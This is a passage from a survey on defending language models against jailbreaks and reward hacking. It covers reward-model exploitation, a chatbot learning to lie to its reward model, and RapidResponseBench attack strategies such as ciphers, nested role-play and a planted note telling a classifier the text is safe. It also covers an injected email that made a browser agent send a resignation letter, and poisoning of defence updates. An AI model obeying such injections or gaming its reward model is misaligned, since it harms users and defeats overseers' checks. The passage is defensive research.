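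One commenter argued that these mistakes needn't be a serious problem if people keep giving feedback. When the chatbot finds an answer that the reward model overrates, people mark it down and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model may have countless other weaknesses, but it only has to judge the answers that the current chatbot gives. On this view, poor robustness means only that the reward model needs more corrections. The commenter expected larger models to need fewer, and noted that companies already used RLHF widely without finding the amount of feedback a major obstacle.

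Gleave partly agreed but thought that the difference in sample efficiency "could be profound". A reward model might generalise from a few corrections, or people might have to correct most of its failures individually. He compared the number of corrections to linear growth in the first case and exponential growth in the second. In the second case, he thought developers might as well drop the reward model and train the chatbot directly on human judgements. He also saw no reason why the corrections in RLHF should work better than deliberate adversarial training, which still leaves models vulnerable.

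To see how large the difference could be, suppose a misleading answer combines one of ten false claims, one of ten styles and one of ten ways of hiding the evidence, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A reward model that learns each claim, style and way of hiding evidence separately might need about 30 corrections, while one that learns only whole combinations would need 1,000. If answers varied in six features with ten options each, instead of three, the numbers would be about 60 and one million.

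The scaling experiments support the commenter and count against the most pessimistic version of Gleave's concern. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token suffixes. A model that had to learn them one at a time would not noticeably improve after 1,000 examples, yet five rounds of training stopped most GCG attacks on several tasks. Larger models also needed fewer examples and were more robust when the tokens were moved a short way into the text.

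But the same experiments also show that generalisation can be limited. Moving the tokens to the beginning defeated the training at every size, and large models started out better but improved no faster than small ones. Similarly, when Zephyr-7B was trained on only GCG suffixes, changed embeddings or paraphrases, some other attack still worked on more than half of the harmful requests. If each new family of attacks requires its own corrections, larger models may need fewer examples for each, but the total still depends on how many families there are, which nobody knows.

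None of these studies measured the process that Gleave and the commenter were arguing about. Howe and colleagues came closest, with tasks in which a model judges which of two conversations is more helpful or less harmful, much as a reward model does. The GCG attack added nonsense to the end of those conversations. A chatbot in training is unlikely to write such nonsense, because developers usually penalise it for straying far from its original way of writing. Gleave and the commenter both thought this penalty was important. It may protect a weak reward model as long as the chatbot needs only a little training.

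Gleave was more worried about training chatbots to do tasks better than any person can. This training might take many more steps, and collecting fresh human judgements throughout could cost too much. Developers would then go longer between corrections to the reward model, giving the chatbot more time to exploit it. The commenter suggested that a chatbot might also learn to lie by practising on the reward model, which would not show up in a count of corrections. Correcting the reward model later would not necessarily undo that habit.

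## Blocking a jailbreak after seeing one example: RapidResponseBench and later methods

The number of corrections a defence needs is easier to measure for jailbreaks than for a reward model. Researchers can show the defence a few successful jailbreaks of one kind, update it, and count how many others of that kind still work. Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench in November 2024 to measure this. They doubted that anyone would soon find a defence that resists every jailbreak from the start, because attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release.

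The strongest defence tested on RapidResponseBench retrains an input classifier after one example of each kind of jailbreak. Other groups have since tried to avoid retraining by storing known attacks or writing rules against them.

### Six attacks and their altered versions

In the benchmark, an input classifier protects a chatbot. An attack succeeds only if it gets past the classifier and the chatbot then gives a harmful answer. Peng and colleagues used three chatbots: GPT-4o and two much smaller models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The classifier was Llama-Guard-2-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Meta had trained to recognise unsafe requests.

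RapidResponseBench includes six published attack strategies and an altered version of each, to imitate an attacker who changes a method after it stops working.

| Strategy | Altered version |
|---|---|
| A second language model rewrites the request until it works | Adds translation, misspellings and stray characters |
| The attacker hides the request in an unfinished table or program | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
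| The attacker tells the chatbot to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it how to begin its answer |
| The attacker fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying | Uses more examples |
| The attacker leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| The attacker writes the request in a simple cipher or number code | Uses Morse code |

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public list of 520. Peng and colleagues drew three groups of 100 and ran the attack strategies on each. The defender is allowed to see successful attacks from one group. The other two are used for testing, one with the same strategies and one with the altered versions. No request appears in more than one group, so a defence can't do well by memorising those it has seen. A separate language model with 70 billion parameters judged whether each answer was harmful.

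The strategy that fills the prompt with examples failed completely at first, because the classifier detected the harmful text in them. Peng and colleagues got it to work by adding a note to the prompt, addressed to the classifier, that the messages were safe. The classifier is a language model and tends to follow instructions in the text it classifies. Even with the note, the strategy never worked against GPT-4o, so the tests on that model used only five strategies.

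### From one example to a thousand variants

One jailbreak is very little to train on, so the defender has a language model write more. Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B an observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the strategy behind the jailbreak and then applied it to the new request. For example, if the observed jailbreak hid a request in the comments of an unfinished program, the new jailbreak would hide the new request in another program. They ran this 1,000 times for each strategy, spreading the runs evenly over many harmful requests.

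With one example per strategy, the defender has seen five or six attacks but trains on 5,000 or 6,000 generated ones. It also uses about as many harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of questions people have asked ChatGPT.

Many of the variants would not work as attacks. One was meant to be a request for instructions to make a bomb from household items, but became a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. In another, a request for help breaking into a network became a muddled question about secure access, though it was encoded correctly. Such requests are almost harmless, but they have the style of the attack, and the defence learns from them as examples of jailbreaks.

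### Five ways to use the same data

Peng and colleagues compared five defences that use these data differently.

Fine-tuning the classifier means training Llama Guard for one pass over the attacks and harmless requests, changing only a small set of added parameters. The score at which it blocks a request is then adjusted so that the whole system refuses the same share of harmless training requests as before.

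The few-shot defence adds examples to the classifier's prompt instead of changing its parameters. For each new request, the examples are the five most similar attacks in the defence's store.

Another defence uses regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. For each known attack, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets up to five tries to write a pattern that matches the attack but none of a fixed set of harmless requests. The system then blocks every request that matches at least one pattern.

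The embedding defence converts each request into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then trains a linear classifier to separate attacks from harmless requests.

In the last defence, Claude writes a reminder to add to the end of the user's request. It revises the reminder until the chatbot refuses the attack but still answers a similar harmless request. The system stores these reminders and uses the one written for the most similar known attack.

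Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks using those strategies and more than 15 for attacks using altered versions. Of every thousand attacks of each kind that worked before the update, about four still worked with the original strategies and about 64 with the altered ones.

The text patterns also did well on the original strategies, with a more than 15-fold reduction after one example. But they and the embedding defence lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the fine-tuned and few-shot classifiers did. For example, a pattern that matches an unfinished program is unlikely to match an unfinished paragraph. The reminders sometimes worked better on the altered attacks than on the originals. Most of the defences improved as they saw more examples.

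Peng and colleagues also measured how much the generated variants helped. They replaced the variants with copies of the one observed example of each strategy, keeping the training set the same size. Averaged over the original and altered strategies, 12% of attacks then succeeded against the fine-tuned classifier, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on 1,000 variants per strategy. The variants also roughly halved the success rate of attacks against the text patterns and the embedding defence. They made little difference to the reminders, which worked better than the fine-tuned classifier when neither used variants.

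Generating more variants helped more than using a more capable generator. Peng and colleagues tried generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Going from the weakest to the strongest lowered attack success against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady. The other defences hardly benefited. A small company could therefore probably use this method with a fairly modest language model.

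### Harmless requests that look like attacks

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned classifier, but Peng and colleagues warn that this may be partly due to their choice of data. They used WildChat both to train the defences and to count wrongful refusals. Llama Guard had probably never trained on WildChat before, so fine-tuning taught it what ordinary WildChat requests look like as well as what the attacks look like. It might wrongly refuse more requests that are unlike those in WildChat.

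The risk is greatest for harmless requests in the style of an attack, such as a student pasting in an unfinished program and asking for help with the comments. The benchmark's generator produces only jailbreaks, so the classifier's training data include such harmless requests only if WildChat happens to contain them.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, address this problem in the training data for a commercial classifier. Before one of their updates, the classifier caught 97.4% of role-play attacks but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless requests in the same test, apparently because it had learned to treat role-play in general as a sign of an attack.

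Their generator writes as many harmless requests as harmful ones. It starts with at least 30 examples of a new attack and extracts a set of rewriting operations. For an attack in classical Chinese, for instance, these include replacing modern words with archaic ones and rearranging sentences. It then applies a few of these operations, o₁ to oₖ, to a stored request s that already has a label:

$$x=o_k(\cdots o_2(o_1(s))\cdots),\qquad \text{label}(x)=\text{label}(s)$$

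A harmless question about cooking stays harmless when written in classical Chinese, so the classifier learns not to block a request for its style alone. After the update for role-play, it caught 97.7% of the attacks and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless requests.

Each update starts with about 4,000 generated samples, but the classifier doesn't need all of them. Ming and colleagues run the old classifier on each sample eight times. They keep every sample that it gets wrong at least once or classifies with an average confidence of 80% or less, plus a smaller number of easy ones. For role-play this left 2,235 samples, which gave practically the same result as the full set. When they also dropped the easy samples, the share of attacks caught fell to 89.4%, so the training set evidently has to include some samples that the old classifier could already handle.

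### Why one example is enough for these attacks

Training on a single jailbreak can help a defence a great deal, whereas ten altered pictures gave image classifiers little resistance to a well-informed attacker. One reason for the difference is that Llama Guard has already learned to recognise harmful requests, so it only has to learn how the jailbreak disguises a familiar kind of request. In the test without variants, it stopped most attacks after training only on the harmless requests and repeated copies of one example per strategy.

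The generator supplies most of the remaining information. Its training text included ciphers, screenplays and computer programs, so it can identify from one example which of these the attacker is using and write more like it. The defender in the Gaussian model had the same advantage when she suspected a particular pattern of changes and needed only one example to confirm it. A defender who has caught ten warped images has no comparable program to work out how they were warped and warp thousands more the same way.

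Blocking an attack is also easier than answering correctly in spite of it. An image classifier has to recognise the frog in a warped picture, but an input classifier can block anything that resembles a known jailbreak. This blocks few harmless requests as long as few of them have the same style.

Even a small model can learn to recognise a type of jailbreak from very few examples. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 137 million parameters, as an input classifier. They first trained it on about 19,000 ordinary safe and unsafe requests. Then they gave it jailbreaks of one type at a time and updated it after each prompt, without generating any variants. They tested ten types of attack. For a typical one, the classifier reached its best result on 50 other prompts of the same type after two updates. Llama Guard, trained in the same way, needed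 four.

Attacks with a fixed template were the easiest to learn. Requests translated into Zulu or encoded in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, took longer, up to 38 updates. A single classifier learned all ten types in turn, moving on once it caught 95% of the current type. By the end, it caught 86% of the Base64 attacks, 92% of the Zulu attacks and all attacks of the other eight types.

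However, these scores are weak evidence about wrongful refusals. Every Zulu prompt in the updates was an attack, and the harmless prompts in the test were in English, so a classifier that had learned to block everything in Zulu would still have scored perfectly. Yang, Fu and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on the English prompts, but a company with Zulu-speaking customers would need a test that includes harmless Zulu prompts.

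### What the benchmark doesn't test

Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks as a fixed test set, so no attacker could search the updated classifier for weaknesses. They acknowledge that someone who knows how the defence responds might design attacks to exploit it. Most of the few-shot defences for images weren't tested against such an attacker either. KataGo's patches stopped the original attacker but not attackers that trained against the patched program. One of the benchmark's attack strategies rewrites a request until it works. An attacker could keep running it against the updated classifier, and the published success rates don't measure how often this would eventually succeed.

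The altered versions also stay close to the originals. An attacker whose ciphers no longer work might switch to a strategy the defender has never seen, and the defender would then have to start again with a new example.

The defence learns all the strategies at once, so the benchmark doesn't measure forgetting either. Ming and colleagues guard against forgetting by training each new version from the same starting model on the samples they kept from every update so far. Their classifier recognised attacks in classical Chinese almost as well after five more updates as it had right after learning them.

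The benchmark also does not test the assumption that providers can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, using checks that may be too slow or expensive to run before the user sees an answer. Peng and colleagues give the defence only examples known to be jailbreaks. If a monitoring system flagged a harmless request, either by mistake or because somebody had planted it, the generator could turn that one error into a thousand training examples.

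### Storing known attacks

A defence that looks up known attacks can use a new example as soon as it is added to the database. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches a database of known attacks for examples similar to each incoming request. A language model infers from these examples what the user really wants and which jailbreak strategy the request uses. When a new strategy appears, the defender adds examples of it to the database without retraining anything. The defender can also choose how strict the system should be.

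The system greatly reduced the success of several strong attacks, including PAIR, in tests on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. It also rejected few harmless requests.

Defenders can also fill such a store without waiting for an attack on their own system. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that regularly collects new jailbreaks from the internet and summaries of attack strategies from research papers. The defence detected 93.1% of attacks across more than ten types of jailbreak before they reached the model.

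A defence that relies on stored attacks may fail to match a new one that differs too much from them. Ming and colleagues criticise retrieval methods for this, and add that these methods can store an attack only after encountering it. But their own method also needs at least 30 examples before it can start, so how well each method generalises from its examples matters more than whether it needs them.

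### Writing rules from failed defences

A defence can store a description of how an attack works rather than its exact wording. The defence in Hu and Hooi (2026), *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, starts with an empty list of rules. A language model scores the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more, the model writes a rule that describes the attack's disguise but leaves out its topic. In one example, the attacker asked for a story in which characters invent further stories, with instructions for hacking a computer hidden inside. The model wrote a rule that the chatbot should refuse harmful instructions in nested role-play. This rule later blocked a request about firearms that used the same disguise.

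A language model first identifies which known disguise, if any, each new request uses and retrieves up to two matching rules. It then decides whether to answer, refuse cautiously or refuse outright. The system makes about three times as many calls to the model as an undefended chatbot and takes 43% longer to answer.

Hu and Hooi sent it four types of jailbreak in batches of 20 attempts. On Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from Google, attack success fell almost to zero after the first batch. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, average success rates fell from between 14.6% and 57.0% to between 0.4% and 3.5%. These averages cover the whole test, including attacks that succeeded before there were any rules.

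Some of the figures for Gemini are puzzling. The reported success rate is 0.1% for three of the four attacks, but AdvBench has 520 requests, so even one success would be about 0.2%. In two of these three cases, about a quarter of attempts succeed without the defence. Since the list starts empty, one would expect several successes in the first batch alone.

It is also unclear how much the rules contributed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same attacks succeeded between 1% and 4% of the time against AegisLLM, a rival defence that checks each request with several language models and keeps no memory. Careful checking may therefore be enough to stop most of these jailbreaks without learning from any example. But Hu and Hooi's own system stopped far fewer attacks when they prevented it from adding rules, so the rules matter at least within their design.

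Learning rules for all four attacks raised the system's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 3.6% with an empty list to 9.6%. This contradicts Hu and Hooi's claim, in the summary of their results, that refusals don't increase as the list grows. They attribute the increase to the model that looks for disguises, which can mistake a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer for an attack.

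### Attackers who respond to the defence

Hu and Hooi say that their rules also withstood an attacker who combined several disguises to avoid matching any rule, but they give no success rate for this test. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) report a more informative test in *Self-Evolving Defense*, using two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revise their prompts after seeing how the defended model responds. The defence also learns during the test, writing new rules after each successful attack and applying them to later requests. In their work on Go, Tseng and colleagues had left this kind of contest, where both sides adapt, for future work.

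Their system defends agents, language models that can use tools as well as answer questions. A judge examines everything the agent did, and if the result was harmful, a language model writes one or more rules about what to look for and how to respond. It groups related rules under a more general one, which may also cover variants that none of the specific rules anticipated. To choose rules for a request x, the system compares it with each rule p by the cosine similarity

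$$s(x,p)=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(p)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(p)\rVert}$$

where φ turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The system adds the three best-matching rules to the agent's instructions, with at most two from the same group, together with the general rules above them.

Le and colleagues added these parts one at a time, so stored attacks and rules can be compared directly on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

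| Defence | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | X-Teaming succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, never updated | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| Stored attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| Separate rules | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Rules grouped under general ones | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Llama Guard 3, a later version of the classifier that Peng and colleagues fine-tuned, did little to stop AutoDAN-Turbo. Storing successful attacks more than halved both attackers' success, and turning those attacks into general rules halved it again. A rule apparently helps block more of the attacker's next attempts than the stored attack it came from does.

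These rules seem to work on altered attacks because they describe the original attack in ordinary language and leave a language model to decide whether a new request fits the description. Peng and colleagues' text patterns, which coped badly with altered attacks, match particular words and symbols instead.

The defence also works better when it keeps adding rules. In another test, X-Teaming attacked an agent based on the model GLM-5.2 and succeeded on 23.4% of requests when the agent had no defence. The rate fell to 13.4% with rules from the first 100 requests only, and to 9.4% when the defence kept writing new ones.

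These attackers had a limited number of attempts at each request. In one run of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo broke the undefended model 98 times, typically on the third attempt. It broke the defended model ten times, typically after eleven or twelve attempts. An attacker allowed more attempts would probably have succeeded more often. The defence learned only from successful attacks, so it didn't change while an attacker was still working on a request.

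Adding rules made the agent slightly worse at harmless tasks. The system wrote 14 rules from 11 harmful episodes in AgentHarm, a test of requests for harmful tasks. With those rules, the agent's score on harmless tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and it refused 5.1% of them, up from none. The score fell further, to 63.1%, when the system could keep adding rules during the harmless tasks. Some of these tasks involved steps that look suspicious, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge classed them as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

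### Choosing between retraining, retrieval and rules

The published results come from very different tests, so the figures below can't be used to rank the methods. Only Le and colleagues let attackers respond to the defence.

| Method | How it updates | Examples of the new attack | Attacks that still succeed | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, fine-tuned classifier | Retraining with generated variants | 1 per strategy | About 1.3% | Slightly more refusals on WildChat |
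| Yang, Fu and colleagues | Retraining after each prompt | Usually 2 | 0% to 10% | Almost no change on ordinary English |
| Ming and colleagues, role-play | Retraining with generated variants | At least 30 | 2.3% | 1.7% blocked, many in the attack's style |
| Le and colleagues, stored attacks | Retrieval | Earlier successes in the test | 42.3% and 19.7% | Not reported separately |
| Le and colleagues, grouped rules | Rules | Earlier successes in the test | 17.8% and 7.8% | 5.1% of AgentHarm tasks refused |
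| Hu and Hooi, Qwen2.5-7B | Rules | Earlier successes in the test | 0.4% to 3.5% | 9.6% refused on XSTest |

The difference between one example and thirty exists partly because Ming and colleagues chose thirty as their minimum and didn't test fewer. Their examples can come from research papers and internal tests, so the company doesn't have to wait for thirty people to succeed with an attack before responding.

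Peng and colleagues' comparison is the fairest test of retraining against its alternatives, because they used the same attacks and variants for all five defences. Retraining protected best against both old and altered attacks and increased refusals the least. Their few-shot defence used retrieval, and their text patterns were a simple kind of rule, but they didn't test rules written in ordinary language. Nobody has yet compared such rules with a retrained classifier on the same attacks, or against an attacker who adapts to both.

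Retraining is slower than storing an attack or adding a rule, either of which can protect the system from the next request onwards. One of Ming and colleagues' updates takes 16 to 24 hours, including generating and checking the data. A defender could write a rule as soon as she has an example and remove it once a retrained classifier is ready. This would keep the list short, which should limit how many harmless requests the rules block.

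## Rapid response in deployed systems: detection, delay and the attacker's next move

RapidResponseBench starts the defender with a successful jailbreak. A company with a deployed chatbot first has to find the jailbreak in its ordinary traffic. After retraining a classifier, it also has to test and release the new version without blocking too many customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they do this, but neither has published much about how long it takes.

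### Anthropic's response to jailbreaks

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are meant for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Classifiers check both requests and answers in real time, and at first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the plan for when somebody gets past the classifiers.

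Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. It expects an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so it worries less about a jailbreak that gets only one answer.

To find these jailbreaks, Anthropic uses slower, more powerful classifiers to review conversations afterwards. This review is more accurate than the live check, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that it comes too late to stop the conversation in which the jailbreak was used. Anthropic also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to anyone who reports a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.

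How fast Anthropic responds to a jailbreak depends on how severe and how widely known it is. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. If the attack reveals a deeper weakness, designing a new defence may take weeks or months.

For the quicker repairs, Anthropic can train a classifier on generated variants of a jailbreak, as Peng and colleagues did. It tested this on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier system. After Anthropic trained the classifier on variants of the older half, the success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but Anthropic warns that releasing it could add days.

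This is encouraging evidence from real attackers, but it doesn't show that a handful of examples is enough. The older half contained about 8,000 prompts, and the variants were added to those. The people who wrote the newer prompts were attacking the old system, so the test didn't measure how well they would have done against the updated one.

The update also increased the share of questions the classifier wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult biology questions. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce these errors.

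### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A year later, Anthropic had to repair a classifier in public. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July.

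Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic gives no success rate for altered versions of the technique, and doesn't say how much of the 19-day suspension it spent on retraining. Much of that time may have gone into talks with the government.

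Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It has since proposed a draft severity scale to help developers and governments agree on such judgements. The scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score zero now because every security scanner can detect it.

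The scale also allows a higher rating when a fix is unlikely soon. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

A company that blocks too much in a hurry may inconvenience its users for much longer than the emergency lasts, because undoing excessive caution can take longer than adding it. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, generating new training data, retraining and testing. In its tests, the update cut biology-related requests sent to the other model by about 85%.

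### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, includes an agent that can read web pages, click and type for the user. Its main problem is prompt injection through the pages and emails it reads. When Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief said the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly (Fortune, 2025). Users were already posting examples of injections that worked.

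Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a way of finding attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. A simulator runs the agent on each injection and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker model can revise an injection several times before finalising it. It has an advantage over outsiders because they can't see the agent's full reasoning.

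In one attack it found, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and uses records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also imitate attacks it sees outsiders using and train the agent on them.

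This resembles the iterated training of the Go program KataGo more than learning from a few examples, since the defender has an attacking program and can generate as many attacks as its budget allows. OpenAI doesn't report attack success rates before or after the update, the number of training examples or the response time. It also doesn't report how well the updated agent resisted an attacker newly trained against it, the test that KataGo kept failing. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

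Some agent vulnerabilities are faster to fix. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined two ordinary security flaws in another OpenAI product, ChatGPT Agent, with a prompt injection. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate users on websites they were logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that OpenAI took from 4 to 8 June to fix AgentForger, another flaw in its agents. An attack that depends on several flaws fails if the developer fixes any one of them, which may not require retraining.

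### Where the time goes

A response has five steps that take time: noticing the attack, confirming that it works and matters, updating the defence, testing the update and releasing it. The companies have published figures for only some of these steps.

| Step | Anthropic, classifier updates | OpenAI, agent vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Not published | Not published |
| Confirming | Not published | Within a day for AgentForger |
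| Updating | 30–40 minutes in a test | Not published |
| Testing | 1–2 hours in a test | Not published |
| Release | Sometimes days | Not published |
| Whole response | Often 1–10 days, or weeks to months for deeper weaknesses | One business day for CAISI's report, four days for AgentForger |

Updating the classifier, the step researchers have worked on most, seems to be among the shortest. If making and testing a classifier takes less than three hours but the whole response takes days, faster training would hardly help. The company would gain more from quicker decisions and automated releases.

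The most important missing figure is how long it takes to notice an attack. OpenAI's fastest repairs began when outside experts reported a problem and explained how it worked, which someone using a jailbreak for a crime won't do.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that attackers succeed ten times an hour, the company has a 5% chance of noticing each success, and updating the defence takes six hours from the moment it notices. These numbers are invented, and the six hours include confirming, testing and release. In general, the expected number of successes is

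$$N=\frac{1}{q}+\lambda T+\frac{\lambda W}{R}$$

where λ is the number of successes per hour before the update and q is the chance of noticing each one. T is the update time in hours, W is the number of hours counted afterwards, and R is the factor by which the update reduces success.

On average, the company notices the 20th successful attack, two hours after the attacks begin. Another 60 succeed during the update. Without an update, 1,680 more would succeed over the following week. If the update reduces that number 15-fold, as Peng and colleagues measured on altered attacks, about 112 still succeed. With the 240-fold reduction they measured on the original attacks, 7 do.

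| | 15-fold reduction | 240-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the company notices | 20 | 20 |
| During the update | 60 | 60 |
| In the week after the update | 112 | 7 |
| Total | 192 | 87 |

With the better classifier, more than nine tenths of the attacker's successes happen before the update takes effect, so even a perfect classifier would prevent only seven more. Most successes against the weaker classifier happen in the week after the update, so improving it would still help a great deal.

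The balance changes if the update takes longer to prepare. If it takes one day, 240 attacks succeed in the meantime, and if it takes ten days, the upper end of Anthropic's range for quick repairs, 2,400 do. Even with only a 15-fold reduction, once preparation takes more than about eleven hours, more attacks succeed before the update is ready than in the week after it.

If all 30 examples that Ming and colleagues require had to come from attacks the company noticed, about 600 attacks would succeed before the update could begin.

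The figure of 20 unnoticed successes is an average, and there is about a one in twenty chance that the first 58 all go unnoticed. Both figures optimistically assume that the company has an independent chance of noticing each success. If the monitoring system misses one use of a jailbreak because it can't recognise the disguise, it will probably miss the next one for the same reason. A company that catches 5% of all jailbreaks might catch most uses of familiar kinds and none of a new kind.

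However, the company can also learn from failed attempts, so it might notice an attacker before their first success. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation, spent several months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, by the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. The institute could continue because OpenAI had switched off its system for banning users.

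### Attackers who adapt and attackers who give up

The calculation assumes that attackers keep trying at the same rate and don't change their methods after the update. Suppose instead that they find a new version of the attack 24 hours after each update, that it restores the old success rate, and that the company again needs two hours to notice it and six to respond. The attack then succeeds at the old rate for eight of every 32 hours. Over a week, about 504 attacks succeed if each update cuts the success rate 15-fold, and about 425 if each cuts it 240-fold.

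The company still prevents most of the 1,680 attacks that would have succeeded if it hadn't responded. But a classifier that is sixteen times better now reduces the number of successful attacks by only about a sixth, because most of them happen before the company's response takes effect. To do much better, the company has to respond faster or make each new version of the attack harder for the attacker to find.

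If some attackers give up, the ones who stay matter most. Suppose nine tenths of the successes come from people who copy a prompt from the internet and leave when it stops working, and the rest come from people who immediately find a way around the update. The persistent group still succeeds once an hour, or 168 times a week. Total successes fall by 90%, but the attackers who left were probably the least dangerous.

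The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's 2025 forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available for at most one day in every five to ten. Under that forecast, a new jailbreak could appear every five to ten days if each repair takes one day, but only every 50 to 100 days if each repair takes ten. Anthropic based the forecast partly on how hard such jailbreaks are to find, and has not published a measurement to compare with it.

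How often new jailbreaks appear depends on how much work it takes to find one. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none took less than 33. After passing seven questions, they still needed at least three hours of active work to pass the last. Their methods met the challenge's definition of universal, but they didn't automatically work on every question.

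The estimates in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, are lower. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system and more than seven hours in a system released six months later. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

Other subjects are less well protected. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies (2025) gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. The institute thinks the strength of a system's safeguards depends mainly on how much effort the developer puts into them. It found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks.

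These times can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 50 hours, because the attackers, questions and definitions of success were different. They are also hours of work, while a company's response time is measured in calendar days. But if a skilled attacker can find a new jailbreak in one working day and the company needs ten days to repair each one, the attacker will usually have a method that works. OpenAI's work with the institute suggests that each repair may make the next jailbreak harder to find, but neither organisation has published how many hours the later jailbreaks took.

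### Protecting the update from poisoning

A system that learns from attackers' inputs gives them a chance to poison its next update, as the 2026 paper *Rapid Poison* showed for rapid response to jailbreaks. A company should therefore treat captured attacks, and any variants a language model writes from them, as untrusted data. It can record where each example came from and limit how much any one account or report contributes to training. People can check a sample before the update begins, particularly examples that were labelled automatically.

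The company also needs a test set that outsiders could not influence, containing both attacks and harmless requests. Comparing the old and new classifiers on it would reveal many unintended changes, although a fixed test can miss a deliberately planted weakness. If the company keeps the old classifier ready, it can undo a bad update quickly.

This checking delays release, and in the example above each extra hour allows ten more successful attacks. A temporary rule can limit the damage in the meantime, and it needs less checking because a person can read it and see what it blocks.

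### When recovery is no substitute for robustness

Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough when a single successful attack can do great harm. In the example, 80 attacks succeed before the update takes effect. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 8%.

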